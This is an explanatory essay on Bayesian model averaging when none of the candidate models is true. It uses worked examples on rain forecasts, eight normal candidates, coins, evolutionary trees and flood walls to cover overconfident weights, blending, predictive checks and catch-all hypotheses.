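# Averaging over hypotheses when none of the candidates is correct

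## What model averaging does and what it assumes

Model averaging methods combine several competing models into one forecast or estimate. An economist with five plausible models of next year's inflation can use only the one that fits past data best, or can average the forecasts of all five, giving more weight to the models that fit better. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, made the standard case for averaging. Analysts who select one model and then proceed as if it had generated the data ignore their uncertainty about the selection, so their inferences are overconfident and their decisions are riskier than they think.

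The best-known version is Bayesian model averaging (BMA), which weights each model by its probability of being true, given the data. That weight has a clear meaning when one of the models generated the data. Usually none did, and Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, call BMA flawed in that situation. Several repairs exist, each of which changes a particular step of the BMA calculation.

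### Bayes' rule with two candidates

A candidate is any hypothesis or model included in the average. Suppose a forecaster has two candidates for predicting rain. Under candidate A, the probability of rain on any given day is 0.3, and under candidate B it is 0.6. Before seeing any weather, the forecaster gives each candidate a probability of one half.

The first day is wet. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. For A the product is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and for B it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Dividing by the total, 0.45, leaves A with a posterior probability of 1/3 and B with 2/3. The BMA forecast of rain for the second day is then

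(1/3 × 0.3) + (2/3 × 0.6) = 0.5.

If the second day is dry, the same step multiplies A's weight by 0.7 and B's by 0.4. The weights become about 0.47 and 0.53, and the forecast for the third day drops to 0.46.

With K candidates M₁ to M_K, data y and any quantity of interest Δ, the general formula is

$$p(\Delta \mid y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\Delta \mid M_k, y)\, p(M_k \mid y), \qquad p(M_k \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid M_k)\, p(M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(y \mid M_j)\, p(M_j)}.$$

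The first expression averages the candidates' predictions, and the second is Bayes' rule for the weights. Candidates A and B have no unknown parameters, so p(y | M_k) is the probability of the observed weather. If a candidate has an unknown parameter, that probability must be averaged over the parameter's prior distribution, and the weights can be very sensitive to that prior. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose estimate is likely to fall between −1 and 1. A normal prior with a scale of 10 is nearly flat over that range. Widening the scale to 100 or 1,000 barely changes the model's predictions, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100.

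### Log score and KL divergence

Statisticians compare forecasts using a score. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, and higher is better. If it rains, a forecast that gave rain a probability of 0.6 scores log 0.6 = −0.51, and one that gave it 0.5 scores log 0.5 = −0.69. *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison* (Vehtari and Ojanen, 2012) gives two reasons for the log score's popularity. A forecaster maximises the expected log score only by reporting their actual beliefs, and the score depends only on the probability given to the event that occurred. Up to rescaling, no other score has both properties.

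Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected log score lost by predicting with one distribution, q, when another, p, is true:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the true chance of rain is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.6, the loss is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) = 0.02 nats per day.

These definitions make it possible to state exactly what is good about BMA. Write w_k for the posterior weights, p_k for the candidates' predictions and p̄ for their weighted average. For any forecast q,

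$$\sum_k w_k\, \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, q) = \sum_k w_k\, \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, \bar p) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, q).$$

The left side is the expected loss from forecasting q if candidate k is true with probability w_k. On the right, the first term does not depend on q, and the last is zero only when q equals p̄. So the weighted average p̄ is the best available forecast. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (Clarke and Yao, 2023) gives the proof in continuous form.

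The proof depends entirely on that "if". After the first wet day, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, the forecaster expects the average forecast of 0.5 to beat candidate B's 0.6 by 0.02 nats. But if the true chance of rain is 0.7, which neither candidate allows, the average has an expected log score of −0.69 and B alone has −0.63, so averaging makes the forecast worse. The forecaster could hardly have known this after one day of weather, but the theorem does not rule it out, because the left side of the equation averages over possibilities that do not include the actual one.

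### When the list leaves out the truth

Statisticians use the term misspecification when no candidate model is the true source of the data. In their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith sorted problems into three kinds according to how the truth relates to the list of models, which they wrote as a script M.

In an M-closed problem, the true model is one of the candidates, but nobody knows which. For example, someone draws a die from a bag that holds one fair die and one loaded die of known bias, rolls it out of sight and reads out the numbers. Vehtari and Ojanen find it hard to name real cases that meet the strict definition, and give the example of a computer simulation in which one of the candidates generated the data.

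In an M-complete problem, the true model is not among the candidates, but somebody could describe it. For example, a farmer may compare three rules of thumb for predicting tomorrow's rain while trusting the weather service's simulation of the atmosphere more than any of them. The farmer keeps the rules because they are quick, and can judge each one against the simulation. Bernardo and Smith call this kind of trusted description a belief model.

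In an M-open problem, the truth is not among the candidate models and nobody can write it down. *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size* (Clarke, Clarke and Yu, 2013) mentions the example of a consumer's purchases over time. A shop can predict these purchases better than chance, but it can't compare its models with a full account of what produces them, because it doesn't have one.

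Authors distinguish M-complete from M-open problems in different ways. For Yao and colleagues, a problem is M-open when a true model exists but the analyst cannot specify its form, because doing so is too difficult or because they lack the time or expertise. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, call a problem M-open only when nobody can conceive of a true model and it is wrong to assume that one exists. They prefer this definition because it keeps the two classes from overlapping. But without a true distribution, "distance from the truth" has no meaning, and an analyst can only compare forecasts with one another. Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024), in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, therefore prove their large-sample results in the M-complete setting, even though the methods they study are meant for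 any list of candidates that omits the true model.

The reply *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* (2018) argues that a real list of candidate models almost never contains the truth, and calls the M-closed case, in which it does, a simplification of reality. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) takes the same view of scientific discovery, where the available models are provisional approximations. Other lists of candidates have similar limits. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level extrapolate from a few measurable trends. Machines that infer what people want choose among reward functions built from the features their designers thought to include. Philosophers are still amending old moral theories and proposing new ones. All three lists contain what people have come up with so far, which is weak evidence that they contain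 the truth.

### What the weights mean when every candidate is false

It seems odd to assign candidate B a posterior probability of 2/3 while being sure that B is false. In *Model selection as point estimation*, Gutiérrez-Peña (2022) gives Bernardo and Smith's position that assigning probabilities to the candidates "does not make sense" outside the M-closed case. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) acknowledges this tension but, like most of the applied literature, still assigns the probabilities.

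*A general framework for updating belief distributions* treats the prior as a belief about which candidate has the smallest KL divergence from the truth. That question has a right answer even when every candidate is false, and data can reveal it. Le and Clarke suggest instead that a weight expresses how much one would rely on a candidate for prediction. The first reading preserves the logic of Bayes' rule, but the probability that a candidate is nearest to the truth need not be the weight it should get in a forecast.

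Some statisticians reject this worry. Gronau and Wagenmakers, in their *Rejoinder* to critics, call the distinction between M-open and M-closed tools illusory. *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* supports them by arguing that the ratio of two models' marginal probabilities measures how much better one of them predicted the observed data, one step at a time, whether or not either is true. In the rain example, A's total log score over one wet and one dry day is −1.56 and B's is −1.43. The difference is 0.13, and e^0.13 is about 1.14, which is the ratio of B's posterior weight to A's. BMA weights are therefore a record of past predictive performance, and they remain meaningful when none of the candidates is true. But averaging with them is no longer guaranteed to give the best forecast, because that guarantee came from treating the weights as probabilities that each model is true.

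### Eight normal distributions

Yao and colleagues use a small simulation to compare ways of averaging. The data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The analyst does not know this and has eight candidates, all normal with variance 1, whose means are the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Each has a prior probability of 1/8. None has a parameter to estimate, so only the weights can be chosen badly.

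The KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared distance between their means. The candidate with mean 3 is 0.4 away from the truth, so its divergence is 0.4²/2 = 0.08 nats. The table gives the divergence for all eight candidates and their BMA weights after a single observation of 3.4.

| Candidate's mean | KL divergence from the truth (nats) | BMA weight after one observation of 3.4 |
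|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.88 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.369 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.334 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 0.111 |
| 6 | 3.38 | 0.014 |
| 7 | 6.48 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 10.58 | less than 0.001 |

One observation leaves the weight spread over several candidates. As data accumulate, nearly all of it moves to the candidate with mean 3.

No set of weights can reproduce the true distribution. No single candidate matches it, and a mixture of two or more of these normals has a variance above 1 because their means differ. Yao and colleagues call the problem M-open because the true model is not among the candidates, but it is not M-open by Le and Clarke's definition, since whoever wrote the simulation can state the true model.

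### Finding the truth, predicting, choosing an act

People average hypotheses for different reasons. Some want to know which hypothesis is true. Others want an accurate forecast, regardless of where it comes from. Still others have to make a decision, such as which medical treatment to fund.

When one of the candidates is true, the same weights eventually work for identifying it, forecasting and choosing between acts. With enough data, the true candidate's weight approaches one. No forecast has a better expected log score than that candidate's, and expected utilities computed from it rank the available acts correctly. The 2018 reply notes that in small samples, BMA can predict worse than methods based on held-out data even when one of the models is true.

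In the running example, the best choice depends on the analyst's purpose. If the goal is to identify the truth, no candidate is correct, and the best substitute is the nearest one, which has mean 3. A mixture can forecast better than that candidate. Putting weight 0.6 on mean 3 and 0.4 on mean 4 matches the true mean of 3.4 and reduces the KL divergence from the truth to about 0.01 nats, from 0.08 for the nearest candidate. Stacking, which chooses weights by their performance on held-out data, is a way to find mixtures of this kind. But the mixture is hard to interpret as a statement about the world because, as Clarke and Yao point out, it is unclear what an average of incompatible models describes physically.

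A better log score does not guarantee a better decision either. Suppose the eight candidates describe a river's highest level each year, in metres, and a flood wall is worth its cost only if the yearly chance of a level above 6 metres exceeds 1 in 150. The true chance is about 1 in 215, so the town should not build. The mixture gives a chance of about 1 in 100, which would lead the town to build anyway. The candidate with mean 3 has a worse log score than the mixture, but it gives a chance of about 1 in 740 and so leads to the right decision. If the break-even chance were 1 in 300 instead, the town should build, and of these two forecasts, only the mixture would lead it to do so. The log score can favour the wrong forecast for this decision because it mainly rewards accuracy where most of the data fall, and levels above 6 metres are rare.

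Health economists face the same difficulty when they compare treatments. According to *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models*, several model structures may fit the data reasonably well and still imply different expected costs and benefits. Vehtari and Ojanen advise scoring predictions by the application's own gains and losses wherever someone can state them. Often nobody can, so analysts use general-purpose measures such as the log score.

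## What Bayesian weights do when every candidate is wrong

### Why one candidate ends up with all the weight

In the running example, BMA moves nearly all its weight to the candidate with mean 3 as data accumulate. The easiest way to see why is to compare it with its closest rival, the candidate with mean 4.

At each observation y, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio of their weights by the ratio of the probability densities they gave to y. On a log scale, multiplying becomes adding. For normal distributions with variance 1, the amount added to the log odds in favour of mean 3 is

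$$\log \frac{p_3(y)}{p_4(y)} = \frac{(y-4)^2 - (y-3)^2}{2} = 3.5 - y.$$

An observation below 3.5 moves weight towards mean 3, and one above 3.5 moves it towards mean 4. The true mean is 3.4, so the expected step is 0.1. This is also the gap between the two candidates' KL divergences from the truth, 0.18 and 0.08, and the match holds for any two candidates j and k and any true distribution p:

$$\mathbb{E}_p\left[\log \frac{p_j(y)}{p_k(y)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_k) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_j).$$

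By the law of large numbers, the average step converges to this value. The log odds then grow in proportion to the number of observations, and the weight of the more distant candidate shrinks exponentially. Since this happens in every pair, the candidate with the smallest divergence eventually gets a weight close to one.

Robert Berk proved a general result of this kind in 1966. For a finite list, the argument above requires independent observations from a single distribution, finite divergences, and a unique nearest candidate with a prior above zero. Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart later gave conditions for infinite families. Roughly, the prior must put enough probability close to the nearest distribution, and the family must be limited enough for data to distinguish that distribution from the rest. When such conditions fail, the posterior may not converge even to the nearest candidate,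 which is one reason to use robust Bayesian methods.

The nearest candidate can still be far from the truth. If the true mean were 40, the winner would be the candidate with mean 8, at a divergence of 512 nats. A single observation of 40 would add 32.5 to its log odds against mean 7, so BMA would immediately give it practically all the weight. The blog post *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* warns that the winning model "can still be arbitrarily far from truth". A weight of one shows only that the other candidates did worse, so a separate test is needed to check whether the winner fits.

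### Confidence in the worse candidate

Each step in the log odds has standard deviation 1, because y does, so after n observations the log odds have mean 0.1n and standard deviation √n. The mean exceeds the standard deviation only after more than 100 observations. The last column of the table counts samples in which the candidate with mean 4, the worse of the two, holds more than 99% of the pair's joint weight, which requires log odds of at least 4.6 in its favour.

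| Observations | Mean log odds for mean 3 | Standard deviation | Samples favouring mean 4 | Samples giving mean 4 over 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 38% | 4% |
| 50 | 5 | 7.1 | 24% | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 16% | 7% |
| 400 | 40 | 20 | 2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 31.6 | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |

The last column rises before it falls. Going from 10 observations to 50 makes a mistake less likely but a confident mistake more likely.

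This could not happen if one of the two candidates were true. Suppose the true mean is 3. The expected value of p₄(data)/p₃(data) is then 1, because averaging the ratio over p₃ cancels its denominator. Since the ratio is never negative, the probability that it exceeds 99 is at most 1/99. With equal priors, a false candidate can therefore get more than 99% of the weight against a true one only about 1% of the time, whatever the sample size. When the true mean is 3.4, the expected ratio is e^(0.4n) instead of 1, so this bound no longer holds.

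The problem is worse when the two candidates are equally wrong, as they would be if the true mean were 3.5. The log odds would then have mean zero, but after 100 observations their standard deviation would still be 10, so one candidate or the other would have over 99% of the joint weight in about 65% of samples. After 10,000 observations, this would happen in 96% of samples. More data would therefore tend to concentrate BMA's weight on one candidate, even though neither is nearer the truth.

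### Coins, evolutionary trees and economic models

In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) studied such ties with a fair coin and two candidates, one giving heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. With an even number of tosses, both candidates keep more than 1% of the weight only if the number of heads is within five of half the tosses. This happens in about 27% of samples of 1,000 tosses and 0.9% of samples of a million.

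They then replaced 0.4 with 0.42, which is slightly nearer the truth than 0.6 and so must eventually receive nearly all the weight. After 1,000 tosses, the worse candidate still had more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of datasets. The rate of such errors stays above 1% from 36 to 11,611 tosses. Yang and Zhu write that the method "may become overconfident before it becomes reliable".

The problem disappears when the candidates are 0.42 and 0.4, even though 0.4 is exactly as wrong as 0.6. The log odds grow by an average of 0.007 nats per toss in favour of 0.42 whether the other candidate is 0.4 or 0.6. But the standard deviation per toss is 0.36 nats when the other candidate is 0.6 and only 0.04 when it is 0.4. Candidates that err in opposite directions assign very different probabilities to each outcome, so every toss shifts a lot of weight one way or the other.

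Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why Bayesian analyses in evolutionary biology can strongly support conflicting family trees. Biologists work out how species are related by comparing possible trees against genetic sequences. Each candidate combines a tree with a model of how sequences change. The model is always a simplification, so every candidate is wrong, including the one with the right tree. Posterior probabilities in this field are usually so close to 100% that biologists commonly report only the exceptions. Yet the favoured tree can change with the choice of species, or when researchers analyse proteins instead of the DNA that encodes them.

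In one simulation, Yang and Zhu generated sequences from a tree with a very short internal branch and let some sites evolve faster than others. They analysed the data as if all sites evolved at the same rate. With 10,000 sites, a wrong tree received more than 99% of the probability in 16.6% of datasets. The simulation shows that one common simplification is enough to produce unwarranted near-certainty, though it cannot show how many published trees are wrong.

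In the coin example, the user could be blamed for leaving the truth off the list, since adding a fair coin would fix the problem. For evolutionary trees, the corresponding addition is a tree on which several species split at the same moment, and Yang and Zhu note that biologists may find such trees implausible. In an M-open problem, nobody can add the truth to the list.

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found similar behaviour in published work. The economists Smets and Wouters had compared nine versions of a model of the US economy that became the starting point for many central bank models. One version had a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 datasets resampled from the original. In 35% of them, one version had a probability above 0.99, but it was not always the same version,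 and five different ones passed that level in at least one dataset. Smets and Wouters continued to use their base version, which had a probability of 0.01. In a brain-imaging study of 25 people, the published analysis gave a probability of 1.00 to the hypothesis that sound enters a speech network through one particular region. Some resampled datasets conclusively supported a different region.

Resampled data only approximate new data, especially for economic time series, which the analyst has to cut into blocks and rejoin, so the 35% is a rough figure. Still, a probability of 0.99 should not move from one model to another when the data change only moderately.

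For linear regression models, Oelrich and colleagues derived how noisy the log odds are. If both models assume an error variance of σ² and the true error variance is σ*², then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log \text{odds}) = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\|\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2\|^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^2 \|H_1 - H_2\|_F^2.$$

Here μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ are each model's closest approximations to the true means, and the last factor measures the flexibility that the two models do not share. The candidates with means 3 and 4 have no free parameters and differ by 1 at every observation, so the formula gives a variance of n, as in the table above.

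Confident errors are therefore most likely when the models disagree widely, when each is flexible in its own way, or when both assume less random variation than there is. The formula does not include distance from the truth, although models that are all very wrong can disagree more with one another. Statisticians sometimes advise choosing a few very different models to represent the full range of uncertainty. Oelrich and colleagues point out that BMA weights are most likely to be overconfident with a short list of this kind. They see less danger in a dense list, where every model has close neighbours.

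### A guarantee that needs no true candidate

BMA nevertheless has a useful property that holds for any data from any source. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weights on K candidates and issues the current BMA forecast before each observation. Multiplying together the probabilities that these forecasts gave to what happened yields the average of the probabilities that the candidates gave to the whole sequence:

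$$\bar p(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, and an average is at most as large. Taking logarithms,

$$\log p_{\text{best}} - \ln K \;\le\; \log \bar p \;\le\; \log p_{\text{best}},$$

where "best" means the candidate with the highest total log score on the data that actually arrived. BMA can never fall more than ln K nats behind it. For eight candidates the limit is 2.08 nats in total, which comes to about 0.002 nats per observation over 1,000 observations. With unequal priors, ln K becomes the logarithm of one over the best candidate's prior probability.

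The result makes the errors in the table look less alarming. In the samples where BMA wrongly settles on mean 4, that candidate has predicted the data better so far. If it later predicts worse, the weight moves back, and the total loss stays under the limit. A forecaster who only wants to do about as well as the best model on the list can use BMA safely, but someone who reads a 99% weight as a finding about the world can be misled.

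### When a fixed blend does better

The same inequality also limits BMA's total log score to at most that of the best single candidate, while a fixed blend can score higher. In the running example, the blend with weight 0.6 on mean 3 and 0.4 on mean 4 gains about 0.07 nats per observation over mean 3 alone. Over 1,000 observations, it should finish about 70 nats ahead of the best candidate, and therefore at least about 70 ahead of BMA.

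For the fair coin, an equal blend of 0.4 and 0.6 gives heads its true probability of exactly 0.5. BMA starts with that blend, but almost all the weight eventually moves to either 0.4 or 0.6, and BMA then loses 0.02 nats per toss.

Blending works here because the candidates err in opposite directions. When both err in the same direction, as in the rain example with a true chance of 0.7, no blend beats the better candidate. So blending can help most when the candidates err in opposite directions, which is also what makes BMA weights so erratic.

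In *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, Minka (2002) responded to a puzzling finding by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos that BMA performed worst among the methods he compared for combining classifiers. Minka argued that BMA is not a method for combining models. He called it "soft model selection" because it assumes that exactly one hypothesis produced all the data and spreads its weights only while there are too few data to show which one.

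Minka's example has three overlapping circles. A point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them, but under each hypothesis the class is the inside of just one circle. An equal vote among the three hypotheses classifies every point correctly. BMA starts with nearly equal weights, then shifts weight towards the circle that fits slightly better, so its accuracy falls as data accumulate. Minka notes that even with error rates of 20% and 19.99%, all the weight eventually goes to the hypothesis with the lower rate.

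His remedy is to keep Bayes' rule but change the list so that each hypothesis is itself a blend. In the running example, the list could contain eleven blends of means 3 and 4, with the weight on mean 3 going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. BMA would then concentrate on the best blend and never fall more than ln 11, or 2.40 nats, behind it.

### What the probability of a false model can mean

Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, uses the axioms of probability to show why giving weight to a candidate known to be false is a problem. When a person's background knowledge implies that a hypothesis is false, the axioms require them to give it a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise that probability above zero. Some statisticians have proposed using odds instead of probabilities. Vassend answers that odds of 5 to 1 between two false models are just as hard to interpret.

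Vassend's own proposal generalises the reading based on KL divergence. A candidate's probability is still the probability that it is the closest to the truth on the list, but the appropriate measure of closeness depends on the analyst's goal. The same knowledge therefore supports different priors for different goals. His example uses straight lines to describe how wind speed in a tropical storm depends on air pressure, when the true relationship is a curve. Two analysts both know that wind speed changes only gently with pressure. One is designing a building to withstand storms and wants the largest error to be small, so they can rule out the steepest lines. The other only needs a line that touches the curve somewhere, so they should favour steep lines.

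This reading matches what analysts usually want to know, but BMA weights do not fit it well. Bayes' rule always favours the candidate nearest to the truth in KL divergence, whatever measure the analyst cares about. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.05 and the candidates give 0.005 and 0.15. An insurer who pays a fixed sum for each wet day should prefer 0.005, which is off by 0.045, to 0.15, which is off by 0.10. But the KL divergence is 0.071 nats for 0.005 and 0.051 nats for 0.15, so the weight goes to 0.15.

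Even when KL divergence is the right measure, BMA's weights can be far from the probability that each candidate is the closest to the truth. For example, suppose the candidates have means 3 and 4, and an analyst knows that the data are normal with variance 1 but has no idea of the mean. After 100 observations with an average of 3.4, the analyst's belief about the mean is a normal distribution centred on 3.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability that the mean is below 3.5, and therefore closer to 3 than to 4, is 84%. From the same data, BMA gives the candidate with mean 3 a weight of 99.995%. Vassend suggests that his reading may sometimes justify a different way of updating, and this example supports that suggestion.

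Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, prefers a hypothetical reading, in which a candidate's probability is the degree of belief one would have in it on the supposition that some candidate on the list is true. On this reading, 99.995% is correct, because if the mean had to be exactly 3 or exactly 4, an average of 3.4 over 100 observations would be about 22,000 times more probable under 3. Sprenger does not think adding a catch-all hypothesis solves the problem. A modeller who knows that the whole list is an idealisation would have to give the catch-all almost all the probability, and could then no longer tell the candidates apart.

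The drawback of this reading, which Sprenger accepts, is that a belief held under a false supposition is no guide to betting. He compares the modeller to an engineer who calculates a cannonball's path from gravity alone and then uses experience and judgement to correct for air resistance. He offers no general method for making the correction.

Vassend argues that the two readings are equivalent, because ranking hypotheses by closeness to the truth amounts to ranking possible worlds by their similarity to the actual one. Niiniluoto (2021) finds the idea basically correct but says the technical details need correcting. The equivalence depends on taking "suppose one of them is true" to mean "imagine the most similar world in which one of them is". Sprenger allows that interpretation of priors but does not require it. If the analyst instead supposes that one candidate produced the observed data,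 the answer in the example is 99.995%, well above the 84% for being nearest. BMA computes the answer under that supposition, so an analyst who wants to know which candidate is nearest has to calculate that separately.

### Vague priors and duplicate candidates

A seemingly harmless choice of prior for a model's unknown parameter can also shift the weights. The tenfold penalty in the example from Yao and colleagues arises because BMA scores a model by its average fit over the whole prior, and making a nearly flat prior ten times wider leaves only a tenth as much probability on the parameter values that fit.

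On the log scale, the penalty is a single deduction of 2.3 nats. A better candidate offsets it in 23 observations at the running example's rate of 0.1 nats per observation, but needs more than 300 tosses at the coin comparison's rate of 0.007 nats per toss. The penalty reflects poor forecasts at the start, before the data had narrowed down the parameter. By the time the analyst uses the weights, the models with the wide and narrow priors may give nearly identical forecasts, so the penalty is a poor guide to which will predict better from then on.

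The other choice is how many similar candidates to include on the list. Yang and Zhu note that two identical models keep half the weight each, however much data arrives. When the list also contains other candidates, duplicating one takes weight from the rest. Suppose we add a second copy of the candidate with mean 4 to the running example and give all nine entries equal priors. After one observation of 3.4, the combined weight on mean 4 is 0.50 instead of 0.33, and the weight on mean 3 is 0.28 instead of 0.37. The mean of the BMA forecast is 3.55 instead of 3.40, even though the copy adds no information.

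The extra copy gives mean 4 an advantage of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which seven observations offset on average. This advantage hardly matters when data are plentiful, but it can decide the result when there are few or none. The analyst can easily correct for exact copies by giving the two copies of mean 4 a prior of 1/16 each and leaving the other seven candidates at 1/8, which restores the original forecast. Near-copies are harder because the analyst must judge how much the two models overlap before dividing the prior between them.

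## Checking the candidates and reserving probability for what is not listed

BMA's weights cannot show that every candidate is bad, however carefully the analyst divides the prior. Bayes' rule rescales the weights to sum to one, so they would stay the same if every candidate's likelihood (the probability it gave to the data) were a thousand times smaller. The analyst has to compare the leading candidate with the data directly to find out whether it fits.

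### Predictive checks

In a predictive check, the analyst picks a feature of the data, works out which values a candidate would usually produce, and sees whether the observed value is among them.

Suppose that 100 observations in the running example average 3.4. BMA gives 99.995% of the weight to N(3,1), the normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1. If N(3,1) were true, the standard deviation of the average (its standard error) would be 1/√100 = 0.1, so the observed average is four standard errors from 3. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur in about 1 in 16,000 such samples. The candidate with mean 4 is six standard errors away. So N(3,1) fits the data badly and gets nearly all the weight only because the other candidates fit worse.

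If a candidate has unknown parameters, the analyst can draw parameter values from their posterior distribution, simulate a dataset from each draw and see where the real data fall among the simulated ones. This check can be too lenient because it uses the same data to fit and test the model. For example, fitting a normal model with a free mean would put the mean close to 3.4, so the model would always pass a check on the average. The analyst needs to check a feature that the fitting did not match, or use new data.

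The choice of feature matters even when a candidate has no free parameters. Suppose the 100 observations have a variance of 1 around their average. The total log score of N(3,1) is then −149.9. Samples that really came from N(3,1) would score −141.9 on average, and about 13% of them would score at least as badly as the actual data, so an analyst who checked only the total log score would see nothing wrong.

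A check can also miss a false candidate when the sample is small. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a check on the average rejects N(3,1) in about 24% of samples of 10 observations, 81% of samples of 50 and 98% of samples of 100. A candidate with mean 3.5 is also false, but it would pass in the example above because its mean is only one standard error from the observed average.

No check can test a model where there are no data. Suppose two quantities start equal, and one grows by 2% a year while the other grows each year by 2% of its starting value. After five years they differ by 0.4%, which measurement error could easily hide, but after fifty years they differ by 35%. The same problem arises with the flood wall, whose value depends on river levels above 6 metres. The true chance of such a level is 1 in 215 a year, so about 63% of hundred-year records contain none.

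### Building a larger model

When the leading candidate fails a check, one remedy is to build a larger model that contains the candidates as special cases. Yao and colleagues consider this ideal, but weight separate models instead because building the larger model can take a lot of thought and computation.

In the running example the expansion is easy, because a single normal model with variance 1 and an unknown mean contains all eight candidates. With a flat prior on the mean, 100 observations averaging 3.4 give a forecast with mean 3.4 and variance 1.01, which is almost exactly the true distribution. Over repeated samples of size n, the expected loss is ½ ln(1 + 1/n) nats, which keeps shrinking as data accumulate. For 100 observations it is 0.005 nats, compared with 0.08 for N(3,1) and about 0.01 for the best blend of means 3 and 4.

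The flexibility is a disadvantage when data are scarce. With five observations the expected loss is 0.09 nats, slightly more than the expected loss from N(3,1), though an analyst with so few observations could hardly be sure that N(3,1) was the nearest candidate. The larger model also still assumes that the data are normal, independent and of variance 1. Each assumption that the analyst relaxes adds a parameter, which needs a prior and more data. Some candidates, such as a farmer's rule of thumb about rain and a simulation of the atmosphere, have no obvious model that connects them.

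*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) expands the list of candidates until it contains any reasonable hypothesis, so that none can be proposed from outside it. Each hypothesis H has the prior 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it. This prior also protects against hypotheses constructed to fit the data. A program that stores the results of 100 coin tosses needs about 100 extra bits, which divides its prior by roughly 2^100. This cancels its advantage over the fair-coin hypothesis, since it gives the observed results probability 1 and the fair coin gives them 2^(−100).

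However, no general procedure can compute K(H), so this solution works only in theory. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) argue in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that even in theory, a prior cannot include every possible truth.

### The hypothesis that the truth is something else

An analyst who cannot describe the missing hypotheses can still reserve some probability for them by adding a catch-all, the hypothesis that the truth is something not on the list. The statisticians George Barnard and Leonard Savage argued over this idea in a 1962 discussion, partly reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Barnard objected that the probabilities of hypotheses can sum to one only if the list is complete, and that nobody can ever complete it. Savage answered that anyone can, by adding "something else". Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something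 else".

To apply Bayes' rule, the analyst needs a likelihood for the catch-all. This likelihood is an average over all the unlisted hypotheses, weighted by how plausible each one is. The analyst knows neither the hypotheses nor the weights, so any value is a guess, and that guess can determine the result.

Suppose hypotheses A and B each have a prior of 0.45 and the catch-all has a prior of 0.10. The probability of the data is one in a million under A and one in ten million under B. The table shows the posterior probabilities for four guesses at the catch-all's likelihood.

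| Likelihood guessed for the catch-all | A | B | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.3% | 0.4% | 95.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30.1% | 3.0% | 66.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 75.6% | 7.6% | 16.8% |
| 1 in 10 million | 89.1% | 8.9% | 2.0% |

With the same data, the first row suggests that the list is useless and the last that it is nearly complete. The prior matters much less here, since doubling it to 0.20 multiplies the catch-all's odds by 2.25, while the guesses in the first and last rows differ by a factor of 1,000.

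A fair coin gives any exact sequence of 20 tosses a probability of about one in a million. Long datasets are improbable in detail under every hypothesis, including the true one, so a likelihood of one in a million is not by itself a sign that A is false and does not favour the upper rows. A predictive check avoids this problem because it compares the data with what A would typically produce, and it needs no rival hypothesis.

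The catch-all also causes a problem in forecasting, because averaging requires a prediction from every entry and the catch-all has none. In the flood example, suppose N(3,1) has 98% of the probability and the catch-all has 2%. Under N(3,1), the yearly chance that the river rises above 6 metres is about 1 in 740. Under the catch-all, it could be anything from 0 to 1, so the combined chance lies between 0.13% and 2.13%. The wall is worth building if the chance is above 0.67%, which falls within that range, so even a 2% catch-all can leave the decision unsettled.

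### How much to reserve

Savage thought the catch-all workable as long as a person could honestly consider it improbable. In the 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford gave a reason to doubt that it is improbable. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories as well as the ones they held. Stanford's main example is nineteenth-century work on heredity. If today's scientists are in the same position, such "unconceived alternatives" deserve a large share of the probability, at least for fundamental theories. A similar argument can be made about moral theories that nobody has proposed yet.

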